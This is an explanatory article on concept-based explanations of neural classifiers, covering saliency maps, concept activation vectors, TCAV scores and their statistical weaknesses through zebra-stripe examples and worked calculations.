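# Explaining classifiers with human concepts: stripes for zebras, white coats for doctors, nuclei texture for tumours

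## What a classifier computes and what counts as a concept

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a picture or a text, to one of several classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which decide through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Anyone can inspect the numbers in that chain, but they do not correspond to words like "striped" or "furry". Concept-based explanations are meant to connect the two by describing how much a property that people can name, such as stripes, matters to a classifier's decisions.

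Much of the discussion concerns a few well-known cases. In the zebra case, a network classifies everyday photographs, and the concept is stripes. In the doctor case, a classifier identifies pictures of doctors, and the concepts are the white coat and the person's gender. In the tumour case, a network detects tumour tissue in lymph node samples, and the concept is the texture of the cell nuclei.

### From pixels to a class score

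A digital picture is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale picture, each number ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue. The image classifier GoogLeNet takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going Deeper with Convolutions*), so it receives a photograph of a zebra as 150,528 numbers.

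The network passes these numbers through 22 layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and replaces negative sums with zero. GoogLeNet has about 6.8 million weights. They start random, and training gradually adjusts them on labelled pictures until the correct class usually gets the highest score. Most layers are convolutional, meaning each unit (or neuron) applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, producing a coarse map of where it responds. One layer in the middle of GoogLeNet has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 map.

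The numbers that a layer produces for an input are its activations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) flatten them into a single list, so the middle layer turns the zebra photograph into a vector of 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers. One can think of this vector as a point in a space with 100,352 dimensions. Every picture has its own point, and a "direction in activation space" is a direction in which such a point could move.

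After the last convolutional layer, GoogLeNet averages each unit's map to one number, and a final layer combines the resulting 1,024 numbers into scores for 1,000 classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum over all classes. Suppose only three classes had scores high enough to matter, with zebra at 9, horse at 7 and tiger at 4. The probability of zebra would be 88%. If the horse score fell to 5, the probability of zebra would rise to 98%, although the zebra score had not changed. A change in a class's probability can therefore come from a rival class. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw scores when they searched for images that typify a class. Studies of concepts differ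 in whether they use scores or probabilities.

### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how fast the score would change if one input number went up slightly and all the others stayed the same, and it does this for every input number. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates this with a score that is a weighted sum of two inputs, where the gradient is the pair of weights. With weights of 3 and −1, adding 0.1 to the first input raises the score by 0.3, and adding 0.1 to the second lowers it by 0.1. A deep network is not a weighted sum, so its gradient differs from picture to picture and is accurate only for small changes. A gradient near zero can also mean that the score has levelled off, and larger changes to the same pixel might still affect it a great deal.

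Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into a picture called a saliency map. They computed how the score of one class changes with each pixel of a photograph, dropped the plus and minus signs, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each position. Small changes to the pixels that are bright in the map affect the score most. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. Because the signs are dropped, the map doesn't show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

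Suppose the map for a zebra photograph is bright along the animal's flank. The map shows only the location, so an analyst can't tell whether the stripes, the short hair, the black and white colouring or the outline mattered. It also covers only one photograph. Kim and colleagues ask what an analyst should conclude from maps of two cats if the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. There is no good answer, because someone would have to look at many maps and form an impression of how much ears matter to the class "cat". The same difficulty arises in judging how much "striped" matters to the whole zebra class. Been Kim, who led the work, argued for a different vocabulary in Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, noting that people describe a dog by its puffy hair rather than by the colour values of pixels 100 to 200.

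There is some evidence that people also misread the maps. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained networks on them. The caption always named the right class for one network and was always a random word for another. They then used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate whether it relied on the object or the caption. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, studied saliency maps from one of the two networks and rated how much the image and the caption had mattered. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were highly confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. The experiment covered two saliency methods and three classes, and the team was proposing a rival method, so it does not settle what a trained analyst could learn from such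 maps.

Another worry is that some saliency maps barely depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the plain gradient maps changed a lot, but two popular refinements, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, essentially traced the outlines in the picture whatever the weights were. Kim and colleagues cite this line of work against saliency maps in general. That criticism is too broad, because plain gradient maps passed this test and concept methods also rely on gradients, taken with respect to activations instead of pixels.

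A saliency map is a local explanation, which covers a single input, whereas a global explanation covers a whole class, such as all zebra pictures. Combining local explanations does not reliably produce a global one, because the explanations for two pictures from the same class can contradict each other. Saliency maps are also post hoc explanations, which the analyst computes for a finished model without changing it. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. For example, a concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those predictions.

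Kim defends the post hoc approach on practical grounds. Companies already run many models that nobody designed to be interpretable, and they are unlikely to replace them. However, a post hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that built-in designs need not assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in some layer, but such designs don't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

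### Three ways to define a concept

In this field, a concept is a property that people can name or recognise. A word alone is not enough for a computation, so each study has to define the concept using example inputs, human labels or a measurement.

Kim and colleagues define a concept with examples. An analyst might define "curly" with pictures of hairstyles and textures, or "striped" with photographs of striped things, usually compared with random photographs. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The concept need not be one of the classifier's classes or appear among the labels in its training data, so a doctor or a lawyer can test an idea of their own. But it must be expressible in the medium, and Kim gives "love" as a concept that would be very hard to show in pictures.

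Labels come from collections that people have already annotated. *Capsule Lens* (2026) takes 1,000 visual concepts from Visual Genome, where annotators drew named boxes around objects and regions in images. For each concept, it keeps the 100 images in which the box fills the largest share. Even in these images, the median box covers only 30% of the image, so a typical example of a concept consists mostly of other things, including whatever usually surrounds the object. For text, it uses 43 categories of meaning that people had assigned to words, and more than a thousand concepts defined as occurrences of particular words in context.

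Some concepts are measurements, which assign a number by a fixed procedure. Examples are the texture of cell nuclei and the rate at which a heart chamber ejects blood, the latter of which Yeh and colleagues list among the medical applications. A measured concept comes in degrees, which suits medicine better than sorting pictures into those with and without the property, but it requires a formula that captures what the doctor means.

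### Word vectors and single neurons

The idea that a direction can stand for a concept was familiar from work on language. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, which a program learns from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers learned from Google News. In these vectors, "man" minus "woman" is roughly equal to "king" minus "queen", so simple arithmetic completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen". The same arithmetic completes "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

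"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" looks for a gender direction by computing the difference between the word vectors in each of ten pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son. The differences were not parallel, partly because some of the words have other uses. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and people "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one. The paper therefore extracts the single direction that best accounts for all ten differences, and this direction explained most of the variation among them. Even with she–he alone, the positions of occupations along the line between the two words correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. A direction built from a few gendered words thus also captured social associations that the words were not chosen to represent.

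In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues looked for concepts in image networks one neuron at a time. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had labelled 584 kinds of object and 47 textures, as well as scenes, parts and materials, mostly down to the pixel. A program added labels for 11 colours. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions, and marked the regions above it. They then divided the area where these regions overlapped with a concept's labelled regions by the total area covered by either. A neuron counted as a detector for the concept if the result was above 0.04. This cutoff is low, but the ranking of networks stayed the same when they changed it.

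The networks' early layers contained mostly colour and texture detectors, while the late layers had more detectors for objects and their parts. In the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. A unit also scores badly if it responds to something missing from Broden, even if its meaning would be clear to a person.

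In the most informative experiment on single units, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of a 256-unit layer, so that each new value was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and if the next layer undoes it, the network makes exactly the same decisions as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. They concluded that training gives individual units a special role. The result also means that counting matching units can miss concepts that are fully present but spread over many units. A direction can represent a concept in either case, since a single unit is a direction along one axis. The concept activation vector, a direction learned from concept examples, later used this approach.

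### Four claims about stripes

A model can represent a concept without using it to classify. Word vectors have no class score, and a unit in an image network may respond to stripes without affecting the zebra score. "The network uses stripes" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a network has a concept of stripes may mean that it encodes stripes, which is to say that its activations contain enough information to tell striped pictures from others. Kim and colleagues test this by training a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary through activation space, and checking it on pictures not used in training. Colours were easy to separate in every layer they examined, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. The test can miss information that no flat boundary can separate, and it doesn't show whether later layers use the information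 it finds.

The claim that the output is sensitive to stripes goes further. It holds when moving the activations slightly in the stripes direction changes the zebra score, which can be tested with the gradient of the trained network itself. The test can mislead when two concepts are correlated. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that depends only on whether an animal is black or white, in a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The directions for "cat" and "white" may then lie close together, so that moving the activations towards "cat" changes the score even though the model ignores species.

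A causal claim requires comparing the same zebra in the same grass with stripes and with a plain coat. If the score is lower with the plain coat, the stripes made the difference. In the example of the cats and dogs, replacing a white cat with a white dog would not change the output, which would expose the mistake. Photographs rarely come in such pairs, so researchers have to construct them or generate them with another model, and the answer is only as reliable as those images.

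Stripes might also be sufficient for the output, meaning that someone who knew only how striped each picture is could work out the network's decisions. For zebras this is implausible, since shirts and tigers have stripes too. Yeh and colleagues show that a concept can influence the output and still be far from sufficient for it. Their example, in a version with three coins, is a model whose output is 1 when the number of heads is odd. Turning over any coin changes the output, yet someone who knows two of the coins can only guess the result. Each coin's average causal effect is zero, because the output is 1 half the time whichever side that coin shows. Conversely, in the cats and dogs example, the species has no effect on the model's output, but someone who knew only the species could predict the output nine times in ten.

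## A concept as a direction: stripes and the zebra classifier

To show that a classifier's zebra score is sensitive to stripes, an analyst needs a direction in activation space that represents stripes and a way to measure how the score changes along it. Kim and colleagues combined the two in Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a post hoc method that produces one number for a whole class, such as all zebra pictures.

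### Finding the direction

The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, and records that layer's activations. If the layer encodes stripes, the activations for the striped pictures should lie mostly to one side of the activations for the random pictures.

Next, the analyst fits a linear classifier to these points. The classifier gives each activation a weight and labels a picture "striped" if the weighted sum of the activations is above a threshold. The points at the threshold form a flat boundary. The weights form a vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side. Scaled to length 1, this vector is the concept activation vector, or CAV, for stripes. A step along the CAV raises the weighted sum more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

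Suppose a layer has only two units, with average activations of (5, 4) for the striped pictures and (1, 1) for the random ones. The simplest method subtracts the random average from the striped one, giving (4, 3), and divides by the length of that vector, 5. The stripes direction is then v = (0.8, 0.6). Kim and colleagues' code defaults to a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundary depends mainly on the pictures closest to it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) compared several methods in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* and found that the resulting directions were very similar. They cite an estimate that subtracting averages is about 46 times faster.

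Real layers are much larger than this. GoogLeNet's middle layer has 100,352 activations, so with perhaps a hundred pictures, some flat boundary will separate almost any two sets, even random ones. Perfect separation of the pictures used for fitting is therefore very little evidence that the direction represents a concept. An analyst who labels random pictures as a concept will also get a direction.

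### From gradients to a TCAV score

Let a be the activations of one zebra picture, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns a into the zebra score. Kim and colleagues use the raw score, before the softmax. The conceptual sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is the rate at which the score changes as the activations start to move along v:

S = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε as ε goes to 0 = ∇h(a) · v

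Here ∇h(a) is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. If S is positive, moving this picture's activations slightly towards stripes raises its zebra score.

The table gives the calculation for five imaginary zebra pictures, with v = (0.8, 0.6).

| Picture | Gradient | Conceptual sensitivity | Positive? |
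|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, 1) | 0.16 + 0.6 = 0.76 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 | no |
| 5 | (0.01, 0) | 0.008 + 0 = 0.008 | yes |

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity, here 4 out of 5, or 0.8. This means that a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score for 80% of the pictures, not that stripes account for 80% of the decision. A TCAV score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score for nearly all pictures, and a score near 0 means that it would do so for hardly any. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

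Picture 5 counts as much as picture 1, although its sensitivity is less than a hundredth as large. Kim and colleagues chose to count signs because the result is easy to interpret for a whole class, and they noted that another measure could include the size of the sensitivities. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of concepts in text classifiers, follows that suggestion and uses the sensitivities themselves. For the pictures in the table, the average sensitivity is 0.31.

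### Repeated runs and the significance test

The direction depends on which random pictures the analyst draws. Kim and colleagues therefore fit it many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time, and compute a TCAV score for each run. A meaningful concept should give consistent scores across runs. To check this, they use a two-sided t-test, which compares the distance between the average score and 0.5 with the spread of the scores. They halve the significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses. If the result is significant, they treat the concept as related to the class, positively or negatively.

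Their published code differs from this description. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Best of both worlds* that the code compares the concept's scores with the scores of directions fitted to random pictures, rather than with a fixed value of 0.5. Kim co-wrote this paper, and the 2018 slides by Kim and colleagues show the same comparison. This comparison is safer because it doesn't assume that meaningless directions score 0.5 on average. The number of runs also varies in practice. The usage example in the code's instructions sets the number of random experiments to 2, which may be enough to try out the software but is far too few to judge consistency.

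Even with 500 runs, a statistically significant concept may not be important. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the average is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5. The concept would easily pass the test, although it raises the class score for barely more than half the pictures.

### Striped against dotted and meshed

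Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. A CAV for stripes fitted against random photographs may partly represent texture in general. For finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs, which are fitted against pictures of other concepts instead. For "striped", for example, they fit the linear classifier to separate striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones.

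The best-known zebra results come from relative CAVs. Yeh and colleagues point out that these are more useful for finding out which of several concepts matters most than for finding out whether a concept matters at all. If a network relied only on the animal's shape, one of the textures might still score higher than the others.

### Results on GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues applied the method to every layer of GoogLeNet and to the last three layers of Inception V3, a later network. The concept of stripes was important for zebras, red for fire engines, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In their slides, Kim and colleagues report a stripes score of 0.9 for zebras. Textures such as stripes influenced the scores in earlier layers, while the signal for a more abstract concept, a person's race, grew stronger towards the output.

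In mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the dotted concept also received a high score for zebras. The significance test removed this result because the scores were not consistent across runs. Among the directions that passed, striped was always the most important concept for zebras. This is good evidence that the runs are worth repeating, since an analyst with a single run might have reported that the network recognises zebras by dots.

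Most people would have guessed these results, so they don't show that the method would expose a network that relied on something unexpected. The dumbbell class is a better example. With only 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts they tried. Earlier researchers had generated pictures that strongly activate a network, and their pictures of dumbbells included an arm. Both methods pointed to the same flaw, which presumably arose because people often hold dumbbells in photographs.

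The team also tried to fool the network by making tiny changes to images. The network then classified an image of random noise as a zebra with a probability of 100%, and a photograph of something else as a zebra with a probability of 99%. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras, and Kim and colleagues suggest that such differences might help to detect attacks. The noise image also shows that a network can give a very high zebra score to a picture in which a person sees no stripes.

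### A check with known answers

Nobody knows for certain what GoogLeNet relies on, so agreement with common sense is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues ran a stronger check with captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, which they also used to study saliency maps. They trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. At 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the right caption. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

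The team again used accuracy on pictures without captions as the estimate of the truth, and built CAVs for both the picture and the caption. As examples of the caption concept, they used images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled, so that only the word remained readable.

The paper reports this comparison for cabs and cucumbers. All four networks could classify cabs without captions, and all had a high TCAV score for the cab picture. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture increased with the noise level. The scores therefore followed the estimated truth in both classes.

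This is the best evidence in the original paper, but it covers only four networks and two very different concepts, a photographed object and a printed word, which are much easier to tell apart than stripes and black-and-white colouring. The estimate of how much each network relies on the caption is also indirect, because a network might use the caption whenever there is one and still classify the picture correctly without it.

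People shown saliency maps of these pictures had answered correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance. For the cab class in the network with always-correct captions, they thought the caption mattered more, although the picture did. Whenever one of the two kinds of saliency map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not.

Yeh and colleagues write that participants could almost always identify the right model when given TCAV scores, but the original paper by Kim and colleagues describes no such test. Kim and colleagues showed people only saliency maps, and compared the TCAV scores with the estimated truth without asking anyone to interpret them. Their slides also mention only saliency maps. Kim is an author of both papers, so the later claim may refer to unpublished work, but Yeh and colleagues give no numbers and don't describe a procedure. The 52% is therefore evidence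 against saliency maps, and there is no matching figure for TCAV.

### From a high score to "the network uses stripes"

A TCAV score of 0.9 is a fact about derivatives. The conclusion that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras follows only with three premises:

1. The direction stands for stripes.
2. If a small step along the direction raises the zebra score, the network relies on what the direction stands for.
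3. A step along the direction matches a change that real pictures could show, such as bolder stripes on the same zebra.

Kim and colleagues offer some support for the first premise. They generated patterns that strongly activate a CAV, and the patterns for knitted fabric and corgis resembled knitted fabric and corgis. They also sorted pictures by how closely each one's activations matched a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. This result is sensible, but it also shows that a direction can include things that merely accompany a concept. A possible problem for the third premise is that a step in activation space may lead to a point that no photograph would produce.

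Premise 2 can fail even if the other two hold, because a derivative gives only the rate of change at the start of a step. The score may rise by a negligible amount, or rise at first and then fall. It may also have already levelled off, so that the derivative is tiny even though stripes raised the score in the first place.

### A significant score for an unused concept

Schrouff and colleagues tested premise 2 with pictures of coloured bars. Each bar was red or green and horizontal or vertical, and colour was independent of orientation. They trained a small network to recognise the orientation, and it classified every test picture correctly. Changing only a bar's colour had almost no effect on the network's output, altering it by about 0.001 on average.

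A linear classifier could nevertheless use the network's activations in every layer to tell red bars from green ones without error. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs, not their sizes, and colour passed the significance test in two of the three layers. The scores for such irrelevant concepts were often close to 0 or 1, and could jump from one extreme to the other when the team refitted the direction on a new sample of pictures.

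The reason is easy to see in the last layer, where the raw class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same list of weights for every picture. If the direction's dot product with those weights is even slightly positive, the sensitivity is positive for every picture and the TCAV score is exactly 1; if it is slightly negative, the score is 0. The score can't fall in between, however little the concept matters. In earlier layers, the gradients differ between pictures, but they may still be similar enough to produce extreme scores.

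*Cause and Effect* (2021) contains another counterexample. The researchers trained AlexNet, an older image network, on captioned pictures in which no dog had the caption "cat", so the caption was a useful sign that a picture did not show a dog. Yet in the network's fifth layer, the derivative of the dog score along a linear "cat" direction was positive for every picture they examined, which corresponds to a TCAV score of 1. This example is less conclusive than the coloured bars, because it counts against premise 2 only if the network learned to treat the caption as evidence against "dog".

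### Sensitivities close to zero

Counting signs also makes scores unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much CAVs and TCAV scores vary with the choice of random pictures. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of each picture's sensitivity shrinks at the same rate.

In experiments with striped, zigzagged and dotted concepts for zebras in the network ResNet-50, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then stopped falling. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to "borderline points", pictures whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. If the true value is exactly zero, the estimate falls above or below zero about equally often, however precise it becomes. If a fifth of the zebra pictures are borderline and their estimates tend to change sign together, the TCAV score will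 keep changing by up to 0.2 between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau found the same pattern in most of their settings, which included tables and text as well as images, and they warn that an analyst might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

Turning the direction by only about 11 degrees, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.436), changes the sensitivity of picture 3 in the table from 0.2 to −0.014. This lowers the TCAV score for the five pictures from 0.8 to 0.6, although the network and the pictures are the same.

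Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many runs with a modest number of random pictures each, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) instead propose using all the available pictures to fit a single direction and replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. The version they consider most principled divides each sensitivity by its standard error and converts the result into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Clearly positive values then count as 1, clearly negative values as 0, and values near zero as about one half.

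If each sensitivity in the table had a standard error of 0.1, the five pictures would count as 1, 1, 0.98, 0 and 0.53. The score would be 0.70 instead of 0.8, mainly because picture 5 would no longer count as a full vote for stripes. Schnoor and colleagues also offer a version with the same average as the multi-run method, and calculate that it reduces the variance by roughly a third under their statistical model.

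Both proposals make the score more reproducible, but neither measures how much a concept matters. With enough pictures, the standard error might fall to 0.002, and the sensitivity of 0.008 would count as 1 again. The gradual count reflects certainty about the sign, which can be high even when the effect is very small. A stable score for colour in the network that recognises bars would still be misleading.

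### Flat gradients

Averaging the sensitivities themselves would help with the coloured bars, because small sensitivities would contribute little. But a concept that matters a great deal can also have a small sensitivity, and the average would understate its importance.

Suppose the probability of "zebra" depends only on s, the amount of stripes, through the formula 1 / (1 + e^(4 − s)). The probability is 1.8% at s = 0, 50% at s = 4, and 98.2% at s = 8. The derivative is 0.25 at s = 4 but only 0.018 at s = 8, so it suggests that stripes hardly matter for a very stripy zebra, even though the probability would fall to 1.8% without them. Schrouff and colleagues similarly point out that raw sensitivities do not show whether a change in the direction of the concept would take a prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

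This flattening, called saturation, is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gradually brightened photographs from completely black to their original brightness while recording the output of an Inception network. For most pictures, the output had levelled off by 20% brightness. Kim and colleagues use the raw class score, which avoids the flattening caused by the final softmax but doesn't remove all saturation, since the outputs of the intermediate layers also levelled off in the 2016 experiment.

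### Adding up the sensitivity along a path

Integrated gradients is the usual way to handle saturation. It averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline is an input meant to contain no relevant information, such as a black picture. In the example with s, the average derivative between s = 0 and s = 8 is 0.12. Multiplying it by the distance of 8 gives 0.96, which equals the rise in probability from 1.8% to 98.2%.

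Schrouff and colleagues applied this idea to CAVs. With a for the activations of the picture and a′ for those of the baseline, they define the integrated conceptual sensitivity as

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × [average of ∇h · v on the straight line from a′ to a]

The first factor is how far the activations move in the concept's direction, and the second is the average sensitivity along the way. Here, h is the predicted probability. Each picture gets its own score, so the explanation is local. For a global explanation, Schrouff and colleagues average the scores over the class without reducing them to signs.

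The formula becomes simpler if the baseline is a′ = a − λv, which is the picture's own activations moved back by λ along the concept direction v. The whole path then runs along v, so the changes along it add up to the total change, and ICS = h(a) − h(a′). A score of 0.3 means that the probability would be 30 percentage points lower at the baseline.

For the coloured bars, the new score was close to 0 for colour and close to plus or minus 0.5 for orientation, as it should be. The team also tested it on a dataset made by pasting objects such as dogs onto scenes such as bedrooms. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. For each concept, they took its score in the network whose task required it and subtracted its highest score in the other network. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the differences for the new score were between 0.73 and 0.92 for six concepts.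 For the ordinary TCAV score, where the ideal difference is 0.5, they were almost all 0 or 1.

Those values depend on the baseline. With a black picture as the baseline, the differences in the same layer shrank to between 0.15 and 0.21, and with a baseline chosen to make the network's output as uncertain as possible, they were no larger than 0.06. Schrouff and colleagues also note that a small λ gives every concept a low score and a large one can make every direction seem relevant. Integration removes an error in TCAV but adds a choice for which there is no agreed rule. It also depends on how well the CAV fits, and the scores became much smaller when there were few example pictures relative to the size of the layer.

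The zebra results were similar in EfficientNet-B3, a more recent network than GoogLeNet. In its last layer, the ordinary TCAV score was high for striped, 0.18 for dotted and 0.0002 for zigzagged. Taken literally, the last figure means that zigzags count against "zebra" in practically every picture. The integrated scores were also high for striped, but those for dotted and zigzagged overlapped with the scores of directions fitted to shuffled labels. Dots and zigzags therefore probably had little effect on the network's output, and the ordinary score had made slight negative sensitivities look strong. In three pictures that the team picked by hand, the score for stripes was higher and the score for "horse" was lower when the camera was closer to the zebra.

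### Guessing what the zebra classifier will predict

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to look at 40 pictures from the internet and guess whether an Inception network would classify each one as a zebra. Many of the pictures were unusual, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. All participants received basic information about the network and some examples of its predictions. One group received only this, a second also saw global scores for six concepts, including "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape", and a third saw both the global scores and the integrated scores for each picture.

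| Explanations | Participants | Correct guesses | Agreement between participants (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 0.35 |
| Global scores | 28 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Global scores and scores for each picture | 23 | 82% | 0.60 |

Kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The global scores did not help, and may have done slight harm. This matters for TCAV, whose main appeal is that it gives a single number for a whole class. Knowing that stripes are important for zebras in general does little to help someone predict what a network will do with a zebra-donkey cross. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that a task about individual pictures, many of them borderline, may not be a fair test of global explanations.

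The improvement with scores for each picture is large, but it may not come from a better understanding of the role of stripes. The integrated score depends on how much the predicted probability changes between the baseline and the picture. When the network gives "zebra" a probability near zero, the scores for all six concepts tend to be near zero too, as happened with the zebra-donkey cross, which the network did not classify as a zebra. Participants could therefore have guessed the prediction from the overall size of the scores, without considering which concept they belonged to. Some did wonder whether scores of zero reliably meant that the network would not predict "zebra". The explanations also helped least on the pictures that the network got wrong, where an analyst would need them most. For these 11 pictures, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, a difference that was not statistically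 significant.

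## Does the direction stand for the named concept?

Concluding from a high TCAV score that a network uses stripes assumes that the direction stands for stripes. Analysts usually check this by testing whether the direction separates new striped pictures from other pictures, but if most of the striped pictures show clothes, a direction for clothes will separate them too. The accuracy of a classifier built on such directions is no better as evidence. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced named concept directions with random ones, and the classifiers were about as accurate as before.

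*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a CAV can differ from its label. The CAV can mean something different in each layer, overlap with other concepts, or depend on where in the picture the concept appears. Other researchers have traced errors to the fitting method and the choice of pictures.

### Separating pictures and describing stripes

The weights that best separate striped pictures from other pictures can point in a different direction from the one in which adding stripes moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two units. Adding stripes to a picture raises the first unit by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true stripes direction is (1, 0). Brightness is unrelated to stripes, but it varies a lot between pictures and moves both units by the same amount, so a high value in the first unit may come from stripes or from brightness.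 Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the effect of brightness, so a good classifier will have weights close to (1, −1). Scaled to length 1, these weights give the CAV (0.71, −0.71), which is 45 degrees away from the true direction.

Suppose the zebra score is the sum of the two units. Adding stripes raises the score by 1, but the sensitivity along this CAV is 0.71 − 0.71 = 0. If the score were the second unit alone, adding stripes would not change it, yet the sensitivity would be −0.71 for every picture and the TCAV score would be 0.

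Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the problem with similar two-dimensional simulations in *Navigating Neural Space*. Their remedy is to predict each activation from the label, rather than the label from the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, this amounts to taking the average activations of the concept examples and subtracting those of the other pictures. In the example above, brightness averages out and the result is (1, 0).

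To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without a printed timestamp. The change in activations within a pair gives the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and all three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were, but the weights were better at separating the pictures. They therefore still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a picture contains a concept.

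They also computed TCAV scores for drawings of birds in which each class had one defining part, such as a wing or beak, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network has to use the defining part. With the difference of averages, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks, but with classifier weights, this happened in only one. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with true directions, because unused concepts can also get extreme scores, as the coloured bars showed.

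Correcting this error takes little computation, since averages are much faster to compute than classifier weights. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing saliency maps of concepts, already uses averages. The size of the error is less clear. Wenkmann and Garreau found that fitting methods agree closely, which seems to conflict with the results of Pahde and colleagues. Both may be right, because a classifier with a strong penalty on large weights ends up close to the difference of averages, so how much the methods differ depends on the settings.

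Averaging removes only variation unrelated to the label. If the striped pictures are brighter on average than the others, brightness becomes part of the "stripes" direction, so the pictures must be chosen to avoid such a difference.

### Two sets of examples for the same concept

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted CAVs for the same 32 concepts twice, once on each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. They used the same network both times, one that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. The directions worked well within their own collections. A picture with the concept scored higher than one without it about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal.

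The team compared the two directions for each concept by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average was only about 0.08, with 0.27 for "ceiling" and a slightly negative value for "rock". The two "rock" directions had almost nothing in common, although each picked out rocks in its own collection.

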